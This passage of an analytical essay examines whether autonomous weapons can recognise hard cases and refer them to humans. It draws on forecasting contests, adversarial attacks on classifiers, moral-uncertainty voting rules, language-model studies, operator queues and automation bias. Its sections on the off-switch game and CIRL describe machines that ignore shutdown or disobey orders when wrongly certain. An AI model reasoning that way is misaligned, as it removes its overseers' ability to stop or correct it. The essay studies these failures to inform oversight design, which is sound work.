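Forecasting contests are a demanding test of machine confidence because forecasters must give probabilities before anyone knows the answer, and the scoring rewards honest ones. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI systems, which it calls bots, and a team of ten professional human forecasters. In spring 2026, the bots and the professionals both answered 99 questions on subjects such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The contest compared the professionals with a team of the ten best bots, and combined the members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions by taking the middle value.

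*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026, and −0.26 that summer, on a scale where zero means equal performance. The bots nearly closed the gap in about a year, and the last two scores are too close to zero to show that either team was better. But the scores only compare the two teams, so a tie does not show that events the bots gave a 90% chance happened 90% of the time.

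Wilson also reports that when Metaculus combined all 274 of the summer's bots, the larger team scored −12.1, far worse than the ten best. Agreement among several systems can therefore be a poor sign of reliability, because many weaker systems can outvote the few that are right.

Another contest, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, the organisers had concluded in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed.

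In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) questions how to interpret part of this result. On some questions, the contest gives forecasters the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome and the price reflects the odds. A program could score well by copying that price. Of the 527 forecasters on the list in August 2026, none had convincingly beaten the price it received. Market prices are hard to beat, so this doesn't make the forecasts bad, but it leaves open how much of the judgement came from the machine, and a weapon would have no such price to copy.

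Public events are also a favourable subject for a machine, because thousands of similar questions have known answers and everyone agrees afterwards about what happened. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI systems now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, but says that researchers still need to find out how their performance declines on other kinds, such as conditional questions about how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

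Estimating the military advantage of an attack also requires estimating what would happen without it, which nobody can observe once the attack has taken place. Good results on ordinary forecasts are therefore a much weaker reason to trust a machine's estimate of the advantage of destroying a bridge than to trust its estimate of how many vehicles will cross the bridge tomorrow.

### When an enemy chooses the inputs

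In nearly all these tests, nobody chose the inputs to defeat the machine. Calibration is an average over a particular mixture of cases, and an enemy can change the mixture. Program B gave 600 of its 1,000 answers at 99% confidence, and only 6 of those were wrong. Suppose all 6 were tractors under camouflage nets, which B mistook for tanks. An enemy who discovers this can put nets over another 200 tractors. The unchanged program will then give 800 answers at 99% confidence, and 206 of them, about a quarter, will be wrong.

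The enemy might do this to make the weapon waste its ammunition, or to provoke it into killing farmers. He could also disguise tanks as something the program confidently dismisses. Recalibrating the program beforehand does not remove these opportunities. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for confident mistakes in image classifiers. The researchers first recalibrated the classifiers by temperature scaling, so that any mistakes they found would be systematic and not just the result of poor calibration. An enemy could carry out a similar search.

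An enemy wouldn't necessarily need a copy of the weapon's software to deceive it. He could watch what it attacks and what it ignores, or train his own program on similar pictures, since an image that deceives one network often deceives another with similar training. For the same reason, an ensemble gives less protection against an enemy than against bad weather. But the enemy can't adjust each pixel the drone's camera records, and has to work with things like paint, netting and heat.

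An enemy can also undermine referral by overloading the human operator, without causing B to make any confident mistakes. Suppose B refers the 70 photographs in its lowest band, and an operator has time to examine 100. The enemy then scatters 300 blurry decoys that B also rates at about 50%. The operator now has 370 referrals, and if he takes them in random order, he will reach only about 19 of the original 70. The weapon's default decides the cases he doesn't reach.

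Changing the threshold does not solve both problems. If the weapon refers fewer cases, the decoys take up less of the operator's time, but more of the weapon's mistakes go unchecked. If it refers more, the enemy can flood the operator more easily, and it still won't refer the netted tractors because B is 99% confident about them. It helps more to add a sensor that the same trick doesn't affect, such as a radar that can detect a tractor's shape through a net.

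An army can also have people check a random sample of the weapon's most confident decisions. If a quarter of those decisions are wrong, a sample of 20 will include at least one mistake more than 99% of the time, so the checks would soon reveal the trick with the nets. The checkers would need a way to find out what was under each net before the weapon fired. The sample will probably miss an enemy who saves the trick for a single important attack.

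## Machines that represent uncertainty about what is right

People can count how many tractors a weapon mistook for tanks by inspecting the targets, but moral mistakes are much harder to count because people disagree about the right answers. Some designers therefore want machines to represent their uncertainty about what is right, and to respond to it by acting more cautiously or referring the decision to a human. Whether this would work depends on what kind of uncertainty the machine represents.

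### Three kinds of doubt about one soldier

A weapon that finds a soldier lying motionless could report *factual doubt*, such as a one-in-three chance that he is wounded. It could report *disagreement*, such as an estimate that 60 of 100 officers would hold fire and 40 would shoot. Or it could report *moral uncertainty*, such as a 70% probability that the right principle is that nobody may shoot a man who may be helpless, and a 30% probability that it is that soldiers may shoot whenever shooting will probably save more lives.

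Each kind of doubt can be high while the others are low. In the convoy and taxi case, every officer might know exactly how many passengers would die and still disagree about the attack. LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* notes that moral uncertainty would remain even with complete information about the world. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) distinguishes it from disagreement, because it concerns competing views that a single agent holds. The members of a unanimous panel may therefore still have good reason to be uncertain.

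Calibration has a clear meaning for doubt about facts, because a tester can check how many of the men the weapon rated as possibly wounded were actually wounded.

Where people disagree about what is right, a tester can check the weapon's prediction of that disagreement as a substitute for calibration. If the weapon predicts that 60% of officers would hold fire, the tester shows the scene to many officers and counts how many would. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, use a similar idea for moral values in written texts. They model the disagreement among human annotators separately from the uncertainty of the language model under test.

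Using people's disagreement to identify hard cases requires a large panel. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged which action was preferable in 100 everyday dilemmas. Any two of them agreed about 65% to 69% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. They agreed almost perfectly about what was best for one particular person in the dilemma, so the difficulty lay in the moral judgement. Small panels can also hide disagreement. If 60% of all officers would hold fire, three officers chosen at random will be unanimous 28% of the time, and a designer who relied on them would label the case easy. Even a large panel shows only what its members think, and officers from the other army or people from the nearest village might divide quite differently.

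There is no agreed test for moral uncertainty. To check whether a machine is right to give a principle a 70% chance of being true, a tester would need many principles that the machine had rated at 70% and a list of which ones were true, which nobody has. The tester could check that the percentages add up to 100, but a fanatic's percentages could pass that check too. Sepielli (2018), in *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, counts the difficulty of assigning intermediate probabilities to moral claims among the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty.

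### Weighing several theories at once

Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality, since philosophers have not settled which moral theory is correct. As Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, explain, he took the method from the philosopher William MacAskill, who treats moral uncertainty as a vote among theories. The machine has a list of theories and a *credence* in each, meaning a degree of belief that it is correct. Each theory also gives every action a score, its *choiceworthiness*. In the simplest version, the machine multiplies each theory's score by its credence and adds up the results:

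W(*a*) = Σₜ C(*t*) · Wₜ(*a*),

where C(*t*) is the credence in theory *t* and Wₜ(*a*) is the score that theory *t* gives to action *a*. The machine then chooses the action with the highest total. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, have implemented this rule by combining the outputs of models built on three ethical theories.

Suppose a weapon has determined that attacking the convoy will kill the people in the taxi, and it must decide whether to attack. One theory counts lives and scores the attack at +10 because destroying the convoy will save more people than it kills. The other forbids knowingly killing bystanders and scores the attack at −30. Both score holding fire at 0.

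| Credence in counting lives | Credence in the prohibition | Total score for attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | +8 |
| 80% | 20% | +2 |
| 75% | 25% | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | −2 |

The designers could have the weapon refer any decision whose total is close to zero, say between −3 and +3. With a credence of 80% in counting lives, the weapon would refer the decision about the taxi to a human. With 95%, the total is +8, so the weapon would attack without referring it. The decision looks clear only because the designers felt sure of one theory, since the facts about the convoy and the passengers are the same and the two theories conflict as sharply as before.

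Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, assume that a machine's credences in moral theories are fixed, based on either the designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people affected. They leave open for future research whether a machine could revise its credences from experience. That would be difficult, because a machine can learn from experience how many passengers died, but deciding how much their deaths should count against a theory requires a moral judgement.

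The scores are as much of a problem as the credences. Neither theory implies that −30 is the right score to weigh against +10. If the designers had chosen −15, a weapon with a credence of 70% in counting lives would score the attack at +2.5 instead of −2, and would favour attacking. Ecoffet and Lehman compare this to measuring one theory in large units and another in units a million times smaller, which gives the second undue influence. They doubt that anyone can put theories this different on a common scale.

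They propose instead giving each theory influence in proportion to its credence, however large its scores are. They tried two ways on simple computer versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the machine diverts it towards someone else. In *Nash voting*, each theory has the same budget of votes to use for or against actions, and the machine weights the votes by credence. In *variance voting*, the machine rescales each theory's scores so that they vary by the same amount on average, then adds them up as before.

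Nash voting did not account for how much was at stake. When the machine had a single decision to make, both theories spent their whole budget on it, so the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track. Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one version, the machine could let the trolley hit a large group, divert it towards two people, or push one large man in front of it. Pushing the man was the best option under a theory that counts harms, while doing nothing was best under a theory that mainly forbids causing harm. Diverting the trolley was a reasonable compromise, but Nash voting in effect never chose it.

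Variance voting did better on both counts, but adding an option that neither theory would ever choose could change its decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added one that would harm a great many people, and in many situations the decision changed from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The theory that counts harms gave the new option an enormous negative score, so rescaling shrank that theory's preferences among the other options. Similarly, a weapon's decision about whether to attack with a small bomb could change because it was also loaded with a much larger one, even if no theory on its list would ever recommend using the larger bomb.

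Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge, citing Kenneth Arrow's theorem, that voting rules have to give up some attractive property. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) argues that the weighted total is undefined under very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, and that every theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must give pathological results in some cases. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, offers a remedy for several known problems, including "swamping", in which a theory with extreme scores dominates the total despite a tiny credence. If designers gave 1% credence to a pacifist theory that scores any killing at −10,000, that theory alone would contribute −100 to the total and the weapon would never fire.

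A machine might also be uncertain about how to handle its uncertainty. *MET* (2026) prompts a language model to select from several methods, including taking the most probable answer, maximising expected value, and choosing the option with the least harmful outcome. With 70% credence in counting lives, taking the most probable answer means attacking the convoy, while maximising expected value means holding fire, because the expected value of attacking is −2. The choice of method therefore needs justifying as much as the choice of theory does, a regress that Sepielli lists as another serious worry.

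A designer could avoid the weighted total by having the weapon refer any case in which the theories on its list recommend different actions. It would then refer the taxi case whatever the credences were, and it would not need a common scale. But somebody still has to choose the theories. The weapon would refer every attack if the list included a pacifist theory, and it would not refer the taxi case if the list left out the prohibition on killing bystanders. With this trigger, the weapon does not have to deliberate about ethics at the moment of decision, which counts against Sparrow's claim about complexity. It must still describe the case correctly to apply each theory. If the software has labelled the wounded soldier an ambusher, the weapon will apply every theory to the wrong act.

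### Counting people instead of theories

Martinho and colleagues make credence in a moral outlook measurable by redefining it as the share of the population that holds that outlook. They demonstrated this with an experiment in which 99 Dutch car commuters each accepted or rejected 16 transport policies. The policies raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and traffic deaths by five a year.

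A statistical model sorted the commuters into three groups by the priorities their choices implied. About 14% cared only about lower tax, and about 22% cared most about travel time. The remaining 65% wanted improvements in everything, especially fewer injuries, and tended to oppose any change that did not bring them. Martinho's team then compared two imaginary AI systems that choose policies for society. One assumed that everyone had the same priorities, and the other weighted the three groups by size. The systems chose differently in 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies, or 1.7%.

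Both systems chose a policy from every pair, so neither used disagreement between the groups as a reason to leave a choice to people. One policy they could have referred would lower tax and travel time but cause more injuries and deaths. The group that valued travel time scored it at 2.9, and the largest group scored it at −0.5. The system that modelled the groups separately combined their scores into a weighted average of 0.48, almost the same as the 0.52 from the system that assumed a single set of priorities. A designer who wanted disagreement to trigger a referral would have to keep the groups' scores separate and look at the gap between them.

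The redefinition also changes what the number means, because Martinho and colleagues begin with moral uncertainty but measure disagreement. If 65% of commuters put safety first, a machine can be calibrated to commuters' opinions without any information about whether those opinions are right. That may be enough for some decisions, such as road tax, where a government has reasons to follow its citizens' priorities, but it is much less adequate for deciding whether to kill someone who had no part in the survey.

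### Whether language models find the hard cases hard

Researchers can test Sparrow's claim about complexity indirectly, by giving language models easy and hard moral questions and checking whether the models are less certain about the hard ones. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues did this with 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). They wrote 687 scenarios in which one of two actions was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian rather than accelerating into him, and 680 in which neither was. In one of the ambiguous scenarios, a terminally ill mother asks for help to die. In another, quoted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a soldier ordered to take a sniper's nest with civilians nearby must decide whether to throw a grenade.

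Scherrer's team asked each question in six forms, using three ways of wording it and two orders for the options, and sampled several answers to each. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the model chooses action *k*. With two actions and logarithms to base 2, a model that splits its answers evenly has an entropy of 1, while one that chooses the same action 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.08.

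An even split across all six forms of the question can arise in two ways. The model may be unsure in every form, or it may be completely sure of one action in three forms and completely sure of the other action in the remaining three. The researchers therefore also measured how consistent each model was between forms. This matters for a weapon because software that puts the question to the second kind of model only once, in one form, will detect no uncertainty.

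Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios, and most were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. This is evidence against the strong reading of Sparrow's objection, that a machine cannot usefully detect hard cases. But some models had clear preferences even in ambiguous scenarios, and the commercial models tended to agree with one another. A trigger that called a human only when two such models disagreed would have missed many hard cases. The test was also fairly easy, because the wrong action in a clear scenario was obvious, such as accelerating into a pedestrian. A weapon would have to distinguish hard cases from ones that differ from them in a single detail. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) used the same scenarios and found that changing the type of question made answers markedly less consistent in the ambiguous ones.

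*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault in the original posts and in altered versions meant to keep the same moral conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered versions and agreed that all 100 kept it.

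Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is little more than noise, since the models gave different verdicts 4% to 13% of the time when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. The way the researchers set the task mattered most. Verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time when the researchers varied where the instructions appeared or whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict. The models asked for more information, or otherwise gave no verdict, mainly when they could answer in any format.

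The instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, especially those in which the model blamed nobody, and this is the most useful result for someone designing a trigger for referral. Verdicts that varied when a model judged the same text repeatedly were also more likely to change when the text was altered, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71 depending on the model. Software could therefore describe a scene to a model in several ways and refer the decision to a human if the verdict changed. It would find many hard cases without having to decide any of them, contrary to what Sparrow's premise suggests.

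Like any check that relies on varying answers, this trigger misses consistent mistakes. The two most consistent models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hardly ever changed their verdicts when they judged the same text again, so repetition alone would have revealed little about their uncertainty. The flip rates also were not measured against correct answers, so they show that a verdict depends on how the case is told, but not which verdict was correct or whether the stable ones were.

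Models can also be decisive where people are not. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose which of two patients should receive the one available kidney, using choices that earlier researchers had given to people. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Models mostly agreed with people when the patients differed only in age or drinking, but diverged from them when several considerations conflicted. People also disagreed with one another in those cases.

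Across 14 such choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers questioned many different people but questioned each model 60 times, and a single person might also be consistent over 60 repetitions. A second test gives more direct evidence. When the researchers added an option such as tossing a coin, people used it and models rarely did. Training the models on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often and brought their choices closer to people's, but did not fully reproduce the human pattern of uncertainty. A weapon built on such a model without this training would seldom refer decisions to a human, even if its designers gave it that option.

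Models seem to do well at the narrower task of noticing moral content. Skorski and Landowska compared three of the best models of mid-2025 with nearly 700 human annotators, using more than 100,000 texts from social networks, news and forums. The models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators at identifying the moral values in a text, and missed far fewer of those values than people did. These models are better than most people at the part of moral judgement that John, the subway passenger, finds hard, at least when the scene is described in writing.

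That last condition limits all of these experiments. People wrote the scenarios, and a person who writes "civilians nearby" has already noticed the civilians. A language model aboard a weapon would receive its description from cameras and other software. If that software writes "enemy fighter in ambush position, debris beside him" when the debris is the torn wrapper of a field dressing, the description omits a sign that he may be wounded, and rewording it will not make the case look ambiguous. Proposals such as *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025), under which a system refers ambiguous cases to human experts, also depend on the description including the relevant facts. The models in these tests are also several generations old as of late 2026, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

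### The off-switch game

A machine that represents its doubt accurately still needs a reason to respond to that doubt by asking a human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine that is designed to seek the best outcome for a human would let that human stop it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or refer the decision to the human by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

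Suppose the machine assigns a 60% probability that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% probability that it is worth −20. The human knows the actual value and always chooses correctly.

| Option | If the action is worth +10 (60%) | If the action is worth −20 (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | +10, because the human allows it | 0, because the human stops it | +6 |

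Asking is best because the human's answer removes the bad outcome and keeps the good one. In general, let *U* be the value of the action and π(*U*) the probability that the human allows it. The advantage of asking over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over the machine's beliefs. Here Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human always chooses correctly. It is positive whenever the machine gives some chance to the action's being good and some chance to its being bad.

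The result bears on Sparrow's objection because the machine needs so little self-knowledge. It needs only a sensible estimate of the probability that the action is bad and good grounds for judging that the human knows better. It does not have to describe the ethical issue or identify what it has overlooked.

However, the incentive to ask shrinks as the machine's confidence rises. Suppose shooting the motionless soldier is worth +10 if he is in ambush and −20 if he is wounded. With a one-in-three chance that he is wounded, shooting is worth 0 on average and asking is worth 6.7. If the software wrongly estimates the chance at one in fifty, shooting is worth 9.4 and asking 9.8. If delay took 1 point off the value of asking, the weapon would still ask in the first case but would shoot in the second. This is the same trade-off as in Chow's rule.

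If the machine is wrongly certain that the action is worth +10, it will rate acting and asking equally, at +10. Any disadvantage to asking, however small, will then make it act, as will any chance that the human will mistakenly refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine certain of what the human wants has no reason to ask unless the human is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car that should not let its only passenger, a toddler on the way to preschool, switch it off.

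A machine that has some doubt may still act without asking if the human sometimes errs. Suppose the machine is 95% sure that an action is worth +10, the action is worth −20 otherwise, and the human answers wrongly one time in ten. Acting is worth 8.5 on average and asking 8.45, so the machine acts. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on five statistics. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists three assumptions behind the result that an uncertain machine defers to the human: asking carries no penalty, the human is rational, and the game happens only once. It shows that minor changes to these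 assumptions can make the machine stop deferring, though it suggests that behaviour close to deference may still prevent the worst outcomes.

Designers could make a machine less certain than its evidence warrants, so that it asks a human more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, past a certain point, extra uncertainty makes the machine less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. A weapon that rated every option as equally likely to be right would refer every decision to its operator, so it would have little advantage over a remotely controlled weapon.

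Moral uncertainty complicates the game because the machine must put good and bad outcomes on one scale before it can calculate the value of asking a human. The figures +10 and −20 are as arbitrary here as they were for the taxi. A machine could instead leave some pairs of options unranked, which theorists call having incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for such designs in work on the shutdown problem. The machine could then refer a decision to a human when it faced an unranked pair, if the designers had left the right pairs unranked.

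### When the doubt leaves out the mistake

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a machine tries to serve a human's goals while learning what they are. The machine in the game is uncertain about the value of an action, but its list of possible values includes the true one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the true value is missing from the list.

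In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows what the risky action is really worth and recommends an action. In nine machines out of ten, the programmers have entered the values correctly. In the tenth, they have typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine calculates 54 where the true value is −50. This machine still correctly treats the two outcomes as equally likely, but it values them at 2 and 54. Both are better than the safe action, so it chooses the risky one whatever the human recommends.

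A faulty machine meets the disastrous case in 5% of games, and the loss averages 2.5 points over all games. Since no game can earn more than 2 points, the human does worse on average than without the machine. An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the machine calculates that stopping is worth 0 and continuing is worth at least 2.

Carey also tries a machine that must stop when the human orders it to, whatever it has calculated. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a stop if the machine ignores the recommendation. This strategy earns 0.9 points on average. The protection fails again if the machine can take a route on which the switch doesn't work. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough reward makes it shut itself down even when nothing is wrong.

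Carey argues that other mistakes in a machine's model would have effects similar to those of the typing error. For a weapon that weighs moral theories, an equivalent mistake would be to leave the correct principle off the list. Such a weapon could be very unsure which of two theories is right, but if both permit an attack, it would have no reason to refer the decision to a human. Its designers could still truthfully say that they had built in moral uncertainty.

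Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a less drastic kind of mistake in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). Their simulated robot infers what a human values from the human's orders, and follows an order only if it seems best by those values. When the human sometimes errs and the robot's model is right, this robot does better than one that always obeys. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

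The researchers then removed from the robot's model some of the features that the human cared about. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than if it had followed every order. A weapon might have this fault if its model of what its commander cared about included enemy numbers and friendly casualties, but not whether an enemy could still fight. It would then treat an order to spare an unconscious man as an error. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it would have been with a correct model. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards models with too many features.

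They also devised a way for the robot to detect when its model is too simple. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, but for each one it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it received. With a good model the answer is nearly always yes, because some set of values will make almost any sensible order the best choice. If the answer is often no, the model probably lacks something, and the robot continues to obey. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing from the model, and equally well when none were.

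This is a small counterexample to Sparrow. The robot compares its predictions with what a person ordered, and can therefore detect that its judgement is unreliable even when it can't identify which features it lacks or make the judgement correctly. A tired doctor can similarly learn from a colleague that her diagnoses are going wrong.

Carey shows that the test can fail when a human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions but the machine's categories do not distinguish them. A weapon might record warning shots and aimed shots alike as "fire". During the trial period, the officer orders a warning shot every time. The weapon predicts "fire" each time, records his order as "fire", and calculates that its predictions are perfect. When the trial ends, it fires at the target. A weapon that records wounded men and ambushers under one label would pass the same kind of test. In both cases, the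 fault that makes the weapon's actions wrong also makes its test results perfect. This part of Sparrow's argument still holds without the claim about equal complexity.

Carey recommends a small module, separate from the rest of the software and simple enough for engineers to verify, that stops the machine on command even if everything else is faulty. In a weapon, this would protect the operator's ability to call off an attack. It wouldn't tell him which attack to call off, and a weapon that refers only hard cases wouldn't alert him when it mistakes a hard case for an easy one. Designers could use a similar module to force referrals, for example by blocking any attack on a person who has not moved for ten minutes until a human answers. That would protect the unconscious soldier behind the wall, however confident the rest of the software was, because the designers had anticipated motionless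 people.

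## After the request: time, links, the human's answer and the official rules

Suppose a weapon holds its fire because the soldier has not moved for ten minutes, and refers the decision to an operator. This helps the soldier only if the request gets through, someone answers it in time, and the answer is better than the machine's own decision would have been. Sparrow's practical objection therefore applies even if machines can notice hard cases. Referring decisions to a human slows a weapon down and makes it depend on communication links. Sparrow adds that a weapon that needs human supervision to attack in complex surroundings is at most semi-autonomous.

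### How long the human has

The anti-ship missile from the earlier example, flying at 300 metres a second, arrives 100 seconds after it appears on the horizon. If the radar takes 10 seconds to confirm the detection, and the ship has to launch an interceptor while the missile is still 10 kilometres away, or 33 seconds from impact, an officer has 57 seconds to receive the request, decide and give the order. If four missiles arrive together, the officer has about 14 seconds for each. A last-resort gun with a range of 2 kilometres has less than 7 seconds to stop a missile, so nobody could answer a request from it. Navies try jamming, decoys and short-range missiles first, and accept full autonomy only for the guns.

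Deciding whether to shoot down a missile heading for a ship is rarely morally hard, since nobody is aboard the missile and the ship's crew may die if it gets through. The lack of time is more serious when the object might be an aircraft with people in it. By contrast, an operator may have an hour to decide about a man lying beside an empty road, if no convoy is due before then. So referral hampers an army most when a case is both urgent and doubtful, and much less otherwise.

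### One operator, several weapons

Sparrow concedes that an army gains from having one operator oversee several weapons, and a rough calculation shows how much of that advantage remains when the weapons refer decisions to the operator. If each weapon has 20 encounters an hour and uses the trigger from the earlier example, which refers 135 of every 1,000 encounters, it sends 2.7 requests an hour. If each request includes 30 seconds of video, the weapon transmits about 2% as much video as a drone that streams it continuously.

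If the operator needs two minutes for each request, eleven weapons would fill his hour. But requests arrive irregularly, so queues form well before that point. Let λ be the number of requests per hour and μ the number he can answer. If requests arrive at random and the time he needs for each varies randomly around its average, the average wait before he looks at a new request is

W = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ).

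| Weapons per operator | Requests per hour | Share of the operator's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.8 | 36% | 1.1 minutes |
| 8 | 21.6 | 72% | 5.1 minutes |
| 10 | 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |

Real waits would probably be longer, because the formula assumes that requests arrive independently. If a crowd flees through an area where eight drones are searching, all eight may send requests within the same minute. An army can put more operators on duty to handle such peaks, but it then saves less on staff.

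Even a weapon that seldom needs its communications link needs it at particular moments, and an enemy can try to jam the link then. A submarine's transmissions may also reveal its position, so its commanders might prefer to treat every hard case as one that no human will answer.

### When nobody answers

A weapon that gets no reply may be unable to tell whether an enemy has jammed the link or the operator is busy with another request. It needs a default action for both situations.

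| Default | Whom it endangers | What an enemy could gain by jamming the link |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and keep watching | Anyone the target may attack, and the weapon itself while it waits | Protection for every target the weapon finds doubtful |
| Withdraw | Anyone the target may attack, and any troops who were relying on the weapon | An area free of the weapon |
| Continue the attack | Anyone the weapon has mistaken for a lawful target | Wrongful killings that discredit the army using it |

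If the weapon holds fire and the motionless soldier is waiting in ambush, the people in the approaching convoy may die. Withdrawing may save the drone, but it leaves them in the same danger and without the drone that could have warned them. If the weapon continues the attack and the man was already wounded, it kills someone the law protects.

Continuing has a particular drawback, because the weapon relies on its own judgement in the very cases that it had picked out as doubtful. Let *a* be the share of requests that a human answers in time, *h* the share of those answers that are wrong, and *m* the share of the same cases that the machine would get wrong. The overall error rate is then

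*a* · *h* + (1 − *a*) · *m*.

If the human is wrong in 10% of referred cases and the machine in 40%, the error rate is 25% when the human answers half the requests and the machine decides the rest. Jamming every request raises it to 40%, the same as if the weapon never referred a decision. A designer who reports only how well the operators decide would miss this.

Holding fire is the natural default against people, for the same reason that Arkin's team made it harder to override a block than to stop an attack. Similarly, the Pentagon's 2023 directive bars semi-autonomous weapons carried by unmanned vehicles from selecting new targets by themselves if communications fail. But holding fire against a missile about to hit a ship may kill the whole crew. Commanders could therefore set different defaults before launch, such as holding fire against anything that may have people aboard and firing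 at a fast object that will hit the ship within 15 seconds. The weapon can apply the time limit using a clock and the object's speed and course, but it still has to identify the object correctly.

The German Bundestag's research service treats broken data links as a special case in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper on human control of autonomous weapons. The paper's criteria for effective control include monitoring the weapon and being able to intervene, and an operator without a link can do neither. Any remaining control has to come from decisions people made before launch, including what the weapon should do by default.

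### What the operator sees

The operator usually knows only what the weapon sends. It might send a close-up of the soldier labelled "enemy fighter, ambush position, 67%", with buttons to approve or refuse the attack. Or it might send the last ten minutes of video, including the ground around the soldier, and ask whether he might already be wounded. The video may show the torn wrapper of a field dressing that is outside the close-up. The weapon correctly referred the decision in both cases, but the close-up could easily lead the operator to the wrong answer.

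A machine that doesn't know why the wrapper matters may crop it out. Sending unedited images avoids this, but uses more bandwidth and more of the operator's time, both of which are scarce.

The label can also mislead him. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking other information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. The instruments were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that usually told them correctly when to act. Students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of those events. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, about two thirds of the students who had it followed the recommendation.

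The trouble arose even though the students had all the information they needed in front of them. An operator is worse off if the machine has also chosen what to show him.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to war, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect. The finding suggests that a short course on an AI system could make operators trust it too much, and that thorough training might avoid this. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey,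 so the experiment doesn't measure how often trained officers would make errors.

Automation bias can remove much of the benefit of a good trigger. In the earlier example, the machine alone would get 20 of 50 hard cases wrong, and the trigger refers 40 of the 50 to the operator, including about 16 of those 20. If the operator judges each case independently and errs in one in ten, he gets 4 of the 40 wrong. With the 4 mistakes the trigger missed, that makes 8 wrong decisions. If he instead accepts the machine's suggestion in two thirds of the referred cases where it is wrong, he approves about 11 mistakes, and the total is about 15, compared with 20 without referrals.

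A designer can therefore have the operator record his own view before the machine shows him its suggestion. De Greef's architecture, in which officer and machine interpret the same scene separately, would suit this if the officer interprets it first.

### The Patriot shootdowns

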